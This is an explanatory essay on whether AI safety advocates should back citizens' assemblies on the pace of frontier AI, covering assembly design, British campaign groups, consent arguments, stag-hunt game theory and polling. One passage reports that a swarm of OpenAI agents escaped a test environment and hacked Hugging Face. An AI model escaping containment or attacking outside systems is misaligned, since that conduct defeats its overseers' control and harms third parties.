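# Should AI Safety Advocates Champion Citizens' Assemblies on AI?

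## What is a citizens' assembly, and who wants one on AI?

A citizens' assembly is a group of residents, usually 50 to 150, chosen by lottery to resemble the wider population. The members hear evidence on a public question, discuss it in small groups and vote on recommendations, which go to the body that asked for them. Citizens' assemblies, citizens' juries and deliberative polls are all mini-publics, which are small, randomly selected groups that deliberate. France has held an assembly on climate change, and Ireland has held them on various constitutional questions.

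Since 2025, some campaigners and political theorists have called for a citizens' assembly on artificial intelligence. Some want it to decide what AI is for and who controls it, while others want it to decide how fast companies may build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems of the day and their successors. AI safety advocates, the people and groups who campaign mainly to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI (mass death, human extinction or a permanent loss of human control), must choose whether to support such an assembly. Some of them already want a slowdown, meaning any deliberate reduction in the pace of frontier development. An assembly might give that policy public backing, but it might also reject it or focus on other questions.

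### From the commission to the government's reply

An assembly begins with a commissioner, the body that calls it, sets its question and receives its report. *Citizens' assemblies*, a guide from the Institute for Government, a London think tank, gives the example of Climate Assembly UK. In 2020 six select committees of the UK parliament asked it how the country could meet its legal target of net zero emissions by 2050. That wording meant members were to discuss how to meet the target, not whether to have it. The commissioner can pay for the assembly, or a separate sponsor can.

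Organisers then choose members by lottery, or sortition. They invite residents at random and draw the final members from those who accept, so that the group matches the population on traits such as age, sex, ethnicity, region and social class. Because people can decline, an assembly on AI could still have a higher proportion of members with a prior interest in AI than the country as a whole.

In the learning phase, experts, interested parties and advocates give presentations and answer members' questions. An advisory group with a range of views usually oversees the choice of material. Organisers may put the presentations online, though not the members' discussions. Members then deliberate, both at small tables and in full session, with facilitators who do not work for the commissioner. Finally, they draft proposals and vote on them.

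Snohomish County, north of Seattle, recently held a citizens' assembly on AI. Forty residents met over three weekends to decide how their local government should use the technology, according to *Assembling in the Age of AI* by New America, a think tank involved in the project. They considered bias, accuracy and the environmental footprint of data centres, as well as whether AI could improve county services. They approved 35 of more than 50 proposals. New America counts over 1,000 hours of collective work, or about 25 hours a member, which is far more thought than most people give to a policy question. But the question was modest compared with how fast frontier AI should be developed.

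Most assemblies are larger and slower. The Institute for Government used 2023 OECD data on 89 assemblies and found that they averaged 85 members, nine meeting days and 17 weeks from first meeting to last. The average cost was £758,094 among the smaller number whose organisers reported it. Citizens' juries averaged 46 people, five days and £83,932.

What happens to the report depends on what the government promised beforehand. In Ireland the recommendations go to a parliamentary committee, which reports to the government. The government can reject any of them but must give its reasons, and it sets a timetable for carrying out the rest. This kind of assembly is advisory, but the government has a duty to reply. An assembly is binding if the government has promised in advance to carry out its recommendations. In Britain such a promise would at first be only political, because ministers would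 still need Parliament to pass any new law, and a later Parliament could repeal it. Critics already complain that assemblies undermine elected representatives, and that complaint is much stronger against a binding assembly than an advisory one.

A citizens' assembly gives some idea of what a cross-section of the public would think about an issue after looking into it, whereas an opinion poll records what people think now, mostly without having done so. Assemblies are less precise than polls, because they are smaller. Even a perfectly random draw of 85 people has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way, against about three for a poll of 1,000, so a narrow vote in an assembly is very weak evidence of what the whole country would think, though a lopsided vote with reasons attached is stronger. Unlike either, a referendum lets every voter take part, and its result carries the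 authority of a national vote, but nobody has to hear any evidence first. Governments can also combine an assembly with a referendum, by letting the assembly work out a proposal and then putting it to the voters.

According to the Institute for Government, supporters of citizens' assemblies think they suit questions with no technically right answer, such as assisted dying. Frontier AI raises both technical questions and questions of this kind. Researchers disagree about the technical question of how likely an advanced system is to escape human control, and society also has to decide how much of that risk to accept, and in return for what.

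### Who is asking

The most insistent demand comes from Pull the Plug, a British protest group. Frieda Lurken, who had earlier helped start the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former story editor for films, founded it at the end of 2025, according to *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, a report by the AI news site Transformer. On its *About Us* page, the group asks the UK government to fund binding citizens' assemblies on AI and to implement what they decide. It says it is not "anti-AI" but objects to the control that a few American companies have over the technology. Most of its complaints concern harms AI already causes, including misinformation, invasions of privacy, the use of artists' work without permission, and environmental damage from data centres. The group writes that it will set up an assembly itself if the government does not act.

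It is a small organisation. It has about 300 members and an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry, according to an October 2026 newspaper report republished as Formosa Deportiva's *Pull the plug*.

Assemble, a second British group, campaigns for assemblies in general and treats AI as one subject among many. Assemble's *Sign up to support citizen-led democracy* describes the group's goal as a "House of the People" to rival the House of Lords. The group held a trial House in July 2025, when 85 people, chosen by lottery from more than 1,000 applicants, met in London for three days and drafted *The People's Charter*. They backed a wealth tax, a ban on corporate lobbying and an arms embargo on Israel, according to Byline Times' *‘House of the People’ Citizens’ Assembly Provides Alternative to UK’s Far-Right Descent* (2025). Molly May-Shelton, a co-founder of Assemble, told The Canary,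 a left-wing news site, that the sitting cost £80,000 and that 80% of it went on hotels and transport. That leaves about £16,000 for recruitment, facilitation, evidence and everything else. A campaign group can therefore afford to run an assembly, but this one had a third of the usual meeting days, and the movement behind it set the programme.

PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, calls instead for a pause in frontier AI development. On 28 February 2026 its British branch marched with Pull the Plug, Assemble and others past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. In its invitation, *March Against the Machines*, PauseAI demanded that the chief executive of every AI company publicly support a pause in principle, meaning that each would stop if all the others stopped at the same time and independent auditors checked. The invitation did not ask for a citizens' assembly. MLex's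 *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), published two days after the march, summarised the coalition's statement to the government. The statement called for binding assemblies and a global pause on frontier research, and neither demand depended on the other.

Counts of the marchers vary widely. Transformer estimates 300 at the peak, and reports Pull the Plug's total of 500 for the whole day, including a meeting afterwards. PauseAI (2026) claimed "more than 300" in its press release, and PauseAI UK later wrote of around 300. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered "thousands". About 300 is probably right, since an organiser with an incentive to claim more gave the same number as a news report. The march was still the largest AI protest Britain had seen. PauseAI's protest the summer before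 drew a few dozen people.

The day ended with a "people's assembly" that Assemble ran for dozens of participants in a Bloomsbury church hall, according to Real Media's *Pull the Plug*. Despite the similar name, it differed from a citizens' assembly because the participants were not chosen by lot. Their discussion could therefore show what marchers thought about AI, but not what the public thinks.

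An earlier petition on the UK Parliament's website, *Hold an urgent Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*, cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes human extinction within 30 years. The petitioner wrote that the government "must enact all recommendations". The petition closed on 24 September 2025 with 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament, and the government responds to petitions at 10,000. Before the 2024 general election neither Labour nor the Conservatives had officially endorsed citizens' assemblies, as the Institute for Government notes, although the Liberal Democrats' 2019 manifesto had promised to use them on the ethics of technology.

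The dispute over the pace of AI became much more public in the summer of 2026. A swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its newest models for two weeks, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), and the Associated Press reported a further pause in September. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on Washington to back an international slowdown. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asked for models to be improved more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours, and Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, recount these statements and doubt that they will slow anything by themselves, because each company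 and each government fears that its rivals will carry on. In the week an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone, 681 people signed up to volunteer for PauseAI, compared with about 100 per week after the Hugging Face attack.

Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, propose a global assembly on the pace of frontier AI, independent of companies and national governments. Tang discussed the broader idea with the legal site Lawfare in October. Frazier (2026) introduced that interview, *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, by observing that polls indicate only broadly which rules the public would accept. A June 2026 report, announced in the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*, recommended a standing UK assembly on AI and society. The recommendation came from a one-day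 event for 99 officials, professionals and members of the public, who were not chosen by lottery. The Citizens' Track on AI, an international campaign, wants governments to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of how they negotiate about AI.

Pull the Plug has since called a second march, for 5 December 2026. Its *Let People Control AI* includes an open meeting afterwards in the programme, to discuss the results of "the UK's first major Citizens' Assembly on AI". That assembly is probably the "AI Sitting" that the House of the People lists on its website, in which case the campaigners have gone ahead without the government.

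The government has started to talk about the pace of AI in terms that safety advocates would recognise. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a 10 Downing Street release of 1 December 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned that AI systems which build their successors without human control would be a "dangerous tipping point". He announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20, and said that the UK's AI Security Institute would publish new standards. These are measures for ministers, diplomats and technical experts. Burnham also said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public", which is hard to reconcile with a binding citizens' assembly but could be compatible with an advisory one.

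### What "championing" could mean

An AI safety group that decides to champion assemblies still has to choose how, and the options vary widely in cost and commitment.

The cheapest way to champion a citizens' assembly is to demand one by signing a petition, joining a march or adding it to a list of policies. But this takes up some of a campaign's limited room for demands. If a group asks ministers for an assembly and an AI pause in the same meeting, the ministers may offer only the assembly and declare the matter dealt with.

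Paying for an assembly is a much larger step. On the figures above, a short one could cost £80,000 and one of ordinary length ten times that. Paying also makes the group a sponsor with an interest in the result, which opponents will point out. The group would get an assembly sooner than if it waited for a government to hold one, but no minister would have promised to respond to it.

Giving evidence requires neither of these. Assemblies routinely hear from advocates during the learning phase, so a safety group could oppose the idea of an AI assembly and still send its best speaker to one. Refusing would be odd, since members would then hear about catastrophic risk from somebody else or not at all.

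Campaigners discuss the commitment to respect the result less than any other, though some of the other commitments imply it. Anyone who asks for a binding assembly is asking the government to carry out recommendations that nobody has yet written. The person behind the 2025 petition feared extinction and wanted every recommendation enacted. If the assembly had recommended building AI faster, the petition would have required the government to do that.

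## Does slowing frontier AI need a public mandate, and could an assembly give one?

Anyone who fears extinction and still wants to put the pace of AI to a vote must expect the vote to bring something that argument alone has not. Usually this is a public mandate, meaning recognised public authorisation that a government can cite for a policy and that opponents find costly to ignore. Put together from several writers, the argument that an assembly could supply a mandate has four premises:

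1. Frontier AI developers impose a grave risk on everyone.
2. The people exposed to that risk have not consented to it.
3. Governments will not accept the cost of restraint unless the public visibly backs it.
4. A citizens' assembly supplies considered backing, which an opinion poll does not.

Someone who accepts all four must also expect an assembly to favour restraint, which depends on what citizens conclude after hearing the evidence.

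Premise 2 is the most clearly moral. It combines the fact that no company asked the public with the moral claim that they should have. Premise 1 mixes an estimate of the danger with a judgement that nobody may impose so much of it on others. Premise 3 and much of premise 4 are predictions about politicians. However carefully an assembly's members deliberate, ministers and voters may not treat their conclusion as public backing. The moral claims could be right and the predictions wrong, in which case AI companies would be wronging everyone on Earth but an assembly that agreed might still change nothing.

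### Risk without consent

The evidence that the risk is grave comes largely from people inside the companies. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that the more senior an employee is, the more worried they tend to be. Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* quotes both. These are personal estimates, and nobody can check them against a record of past cases. President Trump dismissed such warnings as exaggerated, according to Eunews' *AI, Europe Must Build the Other Road* (2026). But premise 1 does not depend on Hubinger's figure, because even a 1% chance of killing everybody would be an extraordinary risk to impose on strangers.

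Sam Altman of OpenAI recently said that the world "should accept some bad things happening for the benefits of this technology". Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, replies that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the point more generally: "Decisions that bind everyone must be made with everyone in the room." Altman partly agrees. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026), he told the UN Security Council in September that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". He wants governments accountable to the public to help shape those decisions.

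The demand for consent is too strong if it means that everyone must agree. No government gets every resident's agreement before it licenses a chemical plant. Consent to a shared risk has to mean authorisation through some fair collective procedure, and the dispute is then over which procedure is adequate. An assembly cannot consent for everyone else, since the people outside it never authorised its members to speak for them. But it can show roughly what people would accept if they had looked into the matter.

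A slowdown also deprives people of benefits without their consent. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, a piece in a partisan American newsletter, gives the example of a man with advanced cancer whose treatment never arrives because a committee thought progress was too fast. The usual reply is that exposing someone to a risk of death is worse than failing to bring them a benefit. Many people accept that distinction, but it weakens as the benefit grows and the estimated risk shrinks, so the consent argument still depends on how large each one is.

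### Two letters

The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence would make public support a condition for developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at almost every mental task. It calls for a ban until there is "strong public buy-in" and scientists broadly agree that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control. The organiser, Future of Life Institute, gives this wording in its announcement, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, and also complains there that companies are going ahead without "broad public consent". Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from both left and right.

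Both conditions are for lifting the ban. The signatories do not ask for public buy-in before a government imposes one, so the burden of meeting the conditions falls on whoever wants to build. This follows from the consent argument. If developers need permission to expose people to a grave risk, restraint is the default and needs no mandate. In practice, restraint needs a mandate only because governments have not adopted that default, which is the claim in premise 3.

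The signatories do not define "strong" or say how to measure buy-in. A poll, a referendum or an assembly might each count. A campaigner for assemblies could reasonably propose an assembly as the test, but would then have to accept that an AI industry with a good safety case might pass it.

The employees' letter of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", is more modest. Its signatories included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Dossier. They ask Washington to back international work on the technology and institutions that countries would need to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the work of building better AI systems. Audrey Tang quotes the request in SayIt's *2026-07-31 Civic Wave* (2026), a transcript of a talk in Japan. The signatories want the means to slow down but leave open when to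 use them, so their central request is narrower than the call for a slowdown that both supporters and critics have described. The request also doesn't mention public consent. The people closest to the technology apparently thought Washington most needed them to push it to develop the tools and find treaty partners.

### The stag hunt

Worried insiders cannot easily slow their companies down, because each company fears that its rivals will carry on. Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, compares this deadlock with the one over the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Companies switched refrigerants only after the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phased those chemicals out, set a date. This is good evidence for shared rules, but it does not show that they need an assembly, since governments negotiated the protocol without one.

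Landemore and Tang develop the point in their September 2026 essay, which describes a race among American companies inside a larger race between the United States and China. The two are linked because "If we slow down, China wins" is the main argument that American companies and officials use against binding rules at home. If the international race ended, the companies would lose that excuse. Dario Amodei's proposal supports this. He writes that labs in democratic countries can slow down only as much as America's lead over China allows, Eunews reports.

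Landemore and Tang think both races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is what many people would call them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other side does. In a stag hunt, a game named after a parable of Jean-Jacques Rousseau's, hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. Any one of them can leave and catch a hare, a sure but smaller meal, but then the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter would rather have the stag, and takes the hare only after losing confidence in the rest. The stag here is a frontier that moves slowly enough to be made safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country can take by racing on.

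On this view, the parties in a stag hunt need assurance, not a single world power to force them to cooperate. Landemore and Tang say assurance requires verification and a witness whom all the parties find credible. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators the kind of access that employees have, which is a start on verification. But the companies would engage those evaluators and define the risk thresholds themselves, which gives a rival company little reason to be reassured and a rival government even less. The independent assembly that Landemore and Tang propose would at least avoid this objection.

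It is less clear that an assembly could do the witness's job. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, another Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that assemblies can set norms about safety and responsibility but usually lack the specialised knowledge to diagnose a technical incident. Members could not tell from a training run whether a company was cheating. They could question the inspectors and vouch for them, but this would help only if the Chinese and US governments both trust the assembly more than they trust the inspectors. A neutral state might also be able to do this. The Business Times' *Pacing AI development is possible. How can Singapore contribute to this?* proposes Singapore as a convenor and testbed for checks that all sides trust.

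Independence would also rule out some convenient ways of consulting people. Noema's *AI Needs Public Feedback At Scale Before It's Too Late* quotes Landemore's suggestion of using the AI companies' best models to put questions to the public, since their products reach about a billion people. The Chinese government would hardly accept a consultation run on American companies' software as neutral.

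### How much trust is enough?

This example uses invented payoffs to show what assurance can do. Two players each choose whether to pace or race. The table gives one player's payoffs, and the other player faces the same choice.

| | Rival paces | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Pace** | 4 | 0 |
| **Race** | 3 | 3 |

If a player thinks its rival will pace with probability *p*, pacing is worth 4*p* on average, and racing is worth 3 whatever the rival does. Pacing is therefore better only if 4*p* > 3, which means *p* must be above 0.75. Two players who are each 70% confident that the other will pace will both race and get 3, although both would prefer to pace together and get 4. If each becomes 80% confident, both will pace, even though their goals haven't changed.

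Verification can raise *p*. It can also reduce the loss from misplaced trust, because a player who quickly sees its rival racing can speed up again before it falls far behind. If the payoff for pacing alone were 2 instead of 0, pacing would have the higher expected payoff when 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) > 3, which is true for any *p* above 0.5.

Suppose we change the original table so that racing against a rival who paces is worth 5, because the winner gains a commanding lead. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 3(1 − *p*), or 3 + 2*p*, while pacing is still worth 4*p*. Racing is ahead by 3 − 2*p*, which is at least 1 because *p* cannot exceed 1. Even a player who is certain that the other will pace does better by racing, so both race and get 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *AI可以衝，治理不能慢*, an editorial in the Taiwanese business newspaper 經濟日報, describes the rivalry between the United States and China in the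 same way. It concludes that a complete halt is unrealistic and that countries should agree on minimum safety rules, testing standards and incident reports.

A witness alone cannot solve this version in a single round. Racing while the other side paces must also carry a penalty of more than 1. A certain penalty of 2 would cut the payoff from 5 to 3 and restore the 0.75 threshold. If inspectors caught only half of all cheating, the penalty would have to be more than 2 to make honesty worthwhile even for a player who fully trusts the other side. Repeated rounds can also deter cheating, because each side can punish the other later, but a decisive lead in AI might leave no later round.

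Much depends, then, on whether 3 or 5 is nearer the truth. Landemore and Tang believe that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead which "might ruin everyone, the leader included". A president who shared Hubinger's fears would probably agree. One who thought them exaggerated may see mostly the prize, and assurances about China will not persuade him to give it up. A public mandate could help by making it politically damaging to race, which is a kind of penalty. But this works on leaders who fear voters, so it would have more effect in Washington than in Beijing.

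### Parliaments already have a mandate

Elected legislatures can restrain AI companies without a citizens' assembly, and the US Congress may soon try. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November 2026 elections. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Even if every Democrat voted for strong AI rules, supporters would need up to 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto.

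Wiblin, a podcast host who wants Congress to act, also cites polling that four in five Americans would keep AI safety rules even if they slowed development. This creates a difficulty for premise 3, which says that visible public backing is necessary for restraint. Campaigners also need that backing to be nearly sufficient, or the assembly will have been wasted effort, and the American case suggests that it is not sufficient when a president is firmly opposed. It may not always be necessary, either. Wiblin thinks some measures could win 70 or more Senate votes now, and gives the popular example of a rule that companies must protect their models from theft. Measures like this involve little sacrifice and do not need a special mandate. Premise 3 is much more plausible when the sacrifice is large, as in stopping a training run while a competitor continues.

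Proponents reply that an election is a poor way to find out what voters want on a single issue. Wiblin himself ranks AI only fourth or fifth among the causes of the backlash, so the election result does not show what pace of AI development voters would choose. Landemore (2026) argues in *Scaling Laws*, a podcast interview, that decisions about AI's purpose and limits should not be left solely to elected officials, experts and companies. In her book *Politics without Politicians*, she goes much further and proposes replacing electoral politics with rotating groups of citizens. According to Internazionale's *Prove pratiche di democrazia* (2026), most promoters instead want to give people a stronger voice within the existing system and are content for elected politicians to have the last word. In Brussels, 45 residents and 15 members of parliament work on proposals together.

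The modest version, an advisory assembly on the pace of AI, is the better one for safety advocates to defend. It can give Parliament information that a general election cannot, and its backers don't have to explain why 100 people chosen by lottery should overrule 650 elected ones.

### Why should everyone else defer?

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that citizens who did not deliberate have no reason to defer to those who did. This objection applies most strongly when an assembly works well. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of the public favours a pause, and that 75% of an assembly does after hearing evidence for four months. A minister can cite the 75%, but an opponent can reply that the members no longer resemble the public and that most voters still oppose the policy. If the assembly had finished at 40%, the opponent could not make this complaint, but the minister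 would have learned little more than a poll had already shown.

One reply is that people regularly accept the verdicts of juries whose trials they did not attend and take doctors' advice without reading the research. A lottery-drawn group has an advantage over a doctor because its members have no professional stake and started with much the same range of opinions as everyone else. But a jury has legal authority that an assembly lacks, and on a contested moral question a voter can reasonably say that the members weighed things differently than she would.

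A better reply does not rely on deference to the assembly. The assembly publishes its reasons, other people argue about them, and Parliament or a referendum decides. On this account, the 75% is not decisive, but it is evidence that the arguments for a pause persuaded people with no prior commitment, which gives voters a reason to look at those arguments. Any mandate then comes from the wider public, so an assembly whose report nobody reads has not produced one.

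The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes the related criticism that research on AI and democracy has focused too much on random selection and deliberation, and too little on enduring publics, which keep shaping how people act together. An assembly meets for a few months and dissolves. In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) cite Swiss Landsgemeinden and New England town meetings among their precedents for public participation, but these are mostly open to every voter and meet repeatedly, so nobody has to defer to a sample.

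### Other countries, and votes for speed

The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the European Union 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026). That leaves about 5% for all other countries, including Britain, where the campaign for an assembly is most vocal. Even if a British assembly recommended a halt and Parliament enacted it, most frontier development would continue elsewhere.

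Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, propose a global assembly, as Landemore and Tang do. A global assembly addresses the problem of representation but makes the problem of authority worse, since there is no world government to receive its report. The United States told the Security Council that it opposed even a global regulator. Dossier's writer adds that nobody could inspect progress inside China, so any agreement would slow only America. That is too confident, because ways to inspect it might still be developed, and the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" asked for that work. It is still a fair warning against signing an agreement before those checks exist.

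Smaller countries also have some leverage. Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr suggest that countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the EU could let AI companies into their combined markets only if the companies accept safety tests and independent audits (summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety*, 2026). Losing those customers would be a real penalty for racing, of the kind the 5-point game requires. A national assembly could help a government justify joining such a bloc, which is a smaller but more realistic goal than setting the world's pace.

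An assembly may also decide that the pace is fine. In 1976 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose mayor feared a plague, asked a board of residents whether Harvard should be allowed to build a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different species. After months of hearings the board let the research go ahead under safeguards much like those scientists had already recommended, and biotechnology companies later settled in the city because its rules were clear, according to Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026). Even Tang, who wants an assembly on the pace of frontier AI, does not want everything slowed. Tang says in SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) that uses known to be safe, such as translation, should keep accelerating, and that computing power should move to them from riskier work.

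Proponents can say that the mandate is worth having because the assembly might vote to go faster. Opponents would have no reason to respect a procedure that could only recommend restraint. That is right, but it won't reassure someone who puts the chance of extinction above 10%, because a vote to go faster does not make the systems any safer. An advocate can hold both views by following the Statement on Superintelligence, which treats scientific consensus on safety and public buy-in as separate conditions. An assembly that voted for speed would meet at most one of them. Advocates who take this position should say so before the assembly meets, because raising it afterwards will look like bad faith.

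## Do citizens support slowing frontier AI once they have heard the arguments?

AI safety advocates often reason that most people already want AI to slow down, so people who study the question will want the same. Miotti and Wasil, who worked for the campaign group Control AI, made an early version of the first claim in *Taking control* (2023). They cited YouGov polling in which 82% of people preferred slowing AI development and 74% wanted policy to stop AI "reaching superhuman capabilities". Newer polls mostly support the claim that people already want a slowdown, at least in the United States. An ordinary poll cannot confirm the prediction that people would want one after hearing both sides.

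### What the pollsters asked

About two thirds of Americans say AI is moving too fast when pollsters ask only about speed. A YouGov (2026) poll for The Economist found 65% at the end of May. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports 64% in late September, from a survey of 2,140 adults on the Associated Press and NORC's probability-based panel. The Hugging Face attack and the industry's own calls for restraint came between the two polls and apparently changed few minds, although results from different pollsters are not strictly comparable.

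Thinking AI is moving too fast doesn't commit someone to a particular remedy, but three other polls asked about remedies. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents chose among four speeds. 최's *미국인 81% "혁신보다 AI 안전 우선* gives the poll's dates and sample, and El Balad's *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي* gives the shares for the two fastest options. The figures in *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) come from the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group that organised the Statement on Superintelligence. For *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute, a think tank focused on AI risk, surveyed likely voters through opt-in web panels, which are less reliable than random samples.

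| Poll | Sponsor | Dates and sample | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | The university | 24–27 September 2026, 1,202 adults | "Stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated", slow down, keep the current pace, or speed up | 30% stop, 47% slow down, 14% keep the pace, 5% speed up |
| Future of Life Institute | Itself (advocacy group) | 29 September–5 October 2025, 2,000 adults | Support or oppose an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% support |
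| Future of Life Institute | Itself | Same survey | When, if ever, companies should develop superhuman AI | 64% never, or not until it is proven safe and controllable |
| AI Policy Institute | Itself (AI risk think tank) | 10–11 June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| AI Policy Institute | Itself | Same survey | Temporary ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |

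Support for stopping is 64% when respondents judge a pause by itself, 30% when they can choose a slowdown instead, and 21% when the alternative is mandatory standards. Some of that spread comes from different dates, samples and definitions. But the two AI Policy Institute results come from the same survey, in which changing the alternative lowered support for the ban by 42 points.

Quinnipiac's poll is probably the best single guide, since it had no advocacy sponsor and offered a full range of speeds. In it, 77% want frontier development slowed or stopped, and most of them would rather slow it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* has the same headline finding from a separate poll that month. These polls are all American, and British opinion may differ.

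### A ban or standards

The AI Policy Institute also asked voters whether companies should hold off building AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it, and 82% agreed. Yet only 21% chose the ban over standards. If every respondent answered both questions, at least 61% agreed that companies should hold off but did not choose the ban.

One possible reason is that people tend to agree with statements a pollster reads to them, which inflates the 82%. Another is that a ban on anything more powerful than today's systems is much broader than a ban on superhuman ones. But the most important reason may be how the standards were described: they would require companies to install guardrails that prevent AI from evading human control. Respondents who believe these guardrails will work would see no need for a ban. If nobody yet knows how to build them, as many safety researchers believe,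 strictly enforcing the standards would halt development, and some of the 66% chose a pause without realising it.

A safety advocate would make this argument to an assembly, and it might well persuade members who began by preferring standards. Opponents would answer that testing catches most problems and that developers learn to control powerful systems partly by building them. Nobody knows which case would persuade more people. Members would probably start out preferring standards, because they can write their own options, so a ban would have to compete with mandatory standards, not just with no regulation. The institute found the same pattern with local data centres: 57% would ban them if the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but only 38% would if the data centre came with guardrails.

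### When the question mentions delay or China

Most Americans still choose caution when a poll question mentions its drawbacks. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would make companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% would not. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77% wanted companies to build AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if that delayed breakthroughs, while 23% preferred speed, even if it led to mistakes. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach and two in ten wanted rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China.

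These questions make caution easy to support. Few people will tell a pollster that they oppose care, and the downside is a delay to unspecified breakthroughs. Respondents are not told which medical treatments would arrive late, or by how many years. An assembly would hear from people who could provide those details, and from others who would dispute their estimates.

In April 2026, the polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they would accept stricter AI rules even at the risk of giving up America's lead to China. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority would, and that more Republicans wanted the rules than opposed them. But a year earlier the firm had found that a majority also wanted to keep the lead, and Gallup reports that 79% think it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than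 other countries. Many people evidently want both safety and the lead when they don't have to choose between them.

America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked the same people the same question before and after they considered the prospect of China leading the world in AI. The share who wanted Americans to develop AI as quickly as possible rose by 14 points, to 33%, while half still preferred limits. The poll is a few years old, and respondents heard only one side's argument. Still, it resembles an assembly more than most polls do, because respondents could change their answers after hearing an argument.

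None of these questions was about America pausing while China continued. Respondents chose "stricter rules", "limits" or "a careful approach", all of which are compatible with building more powerful systems every year. A joint pause by several countries would avoid the problem of America pausing alone, but only 55% of voters polled by the AI Policy Institute supported coordinating with allies on standards, and 26% opposed it. The majority for domestic standards was much larger.

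### How much people care

People may change an opinion they gave in a quick phone poll after a weekend of hearing evidence. Their views are usually less settled on issues they rarely think about, and AI still seems to matter moderately to them compared with other issues, judging by Wiblin's ranking of what drove November's election results. Polls on AI are therefore a poorer guide to an assembly's conclusions than polls on an issue that mattered more to them, but this doesn't indicate which way the assembly's members would move.

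Extinction is also a minority worry when pollsters list it beside other risks. In the ABC News, Washington Post and Ipsos poll reported in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction from the growth of AI, compared with 73% for hacking and 65% for the loss of many jobs. Quinnipiac found that 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but that total combines 38% who were very concerned with 35% who were somewhat concerned. Asked which worried them more, 52% of Quinnipiac's respondents chose people using AI to do harm and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves.

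A person can support a slowdown because of jobs or hacking and never think about extinction. This helps advocates who want a majority, but they could lose some members' support during an assembly if witnesses proposed more direct solutions, such as retraining displaced workers or improving computer security.

### People who know more, or have just heard the case

The Future of Life Institute's survey suggests that better-informed people are more cautious about AI. The survey included a quiz on what AI can already do, on which 24% of respondents scored high. Of these, 79% thought potential extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025).

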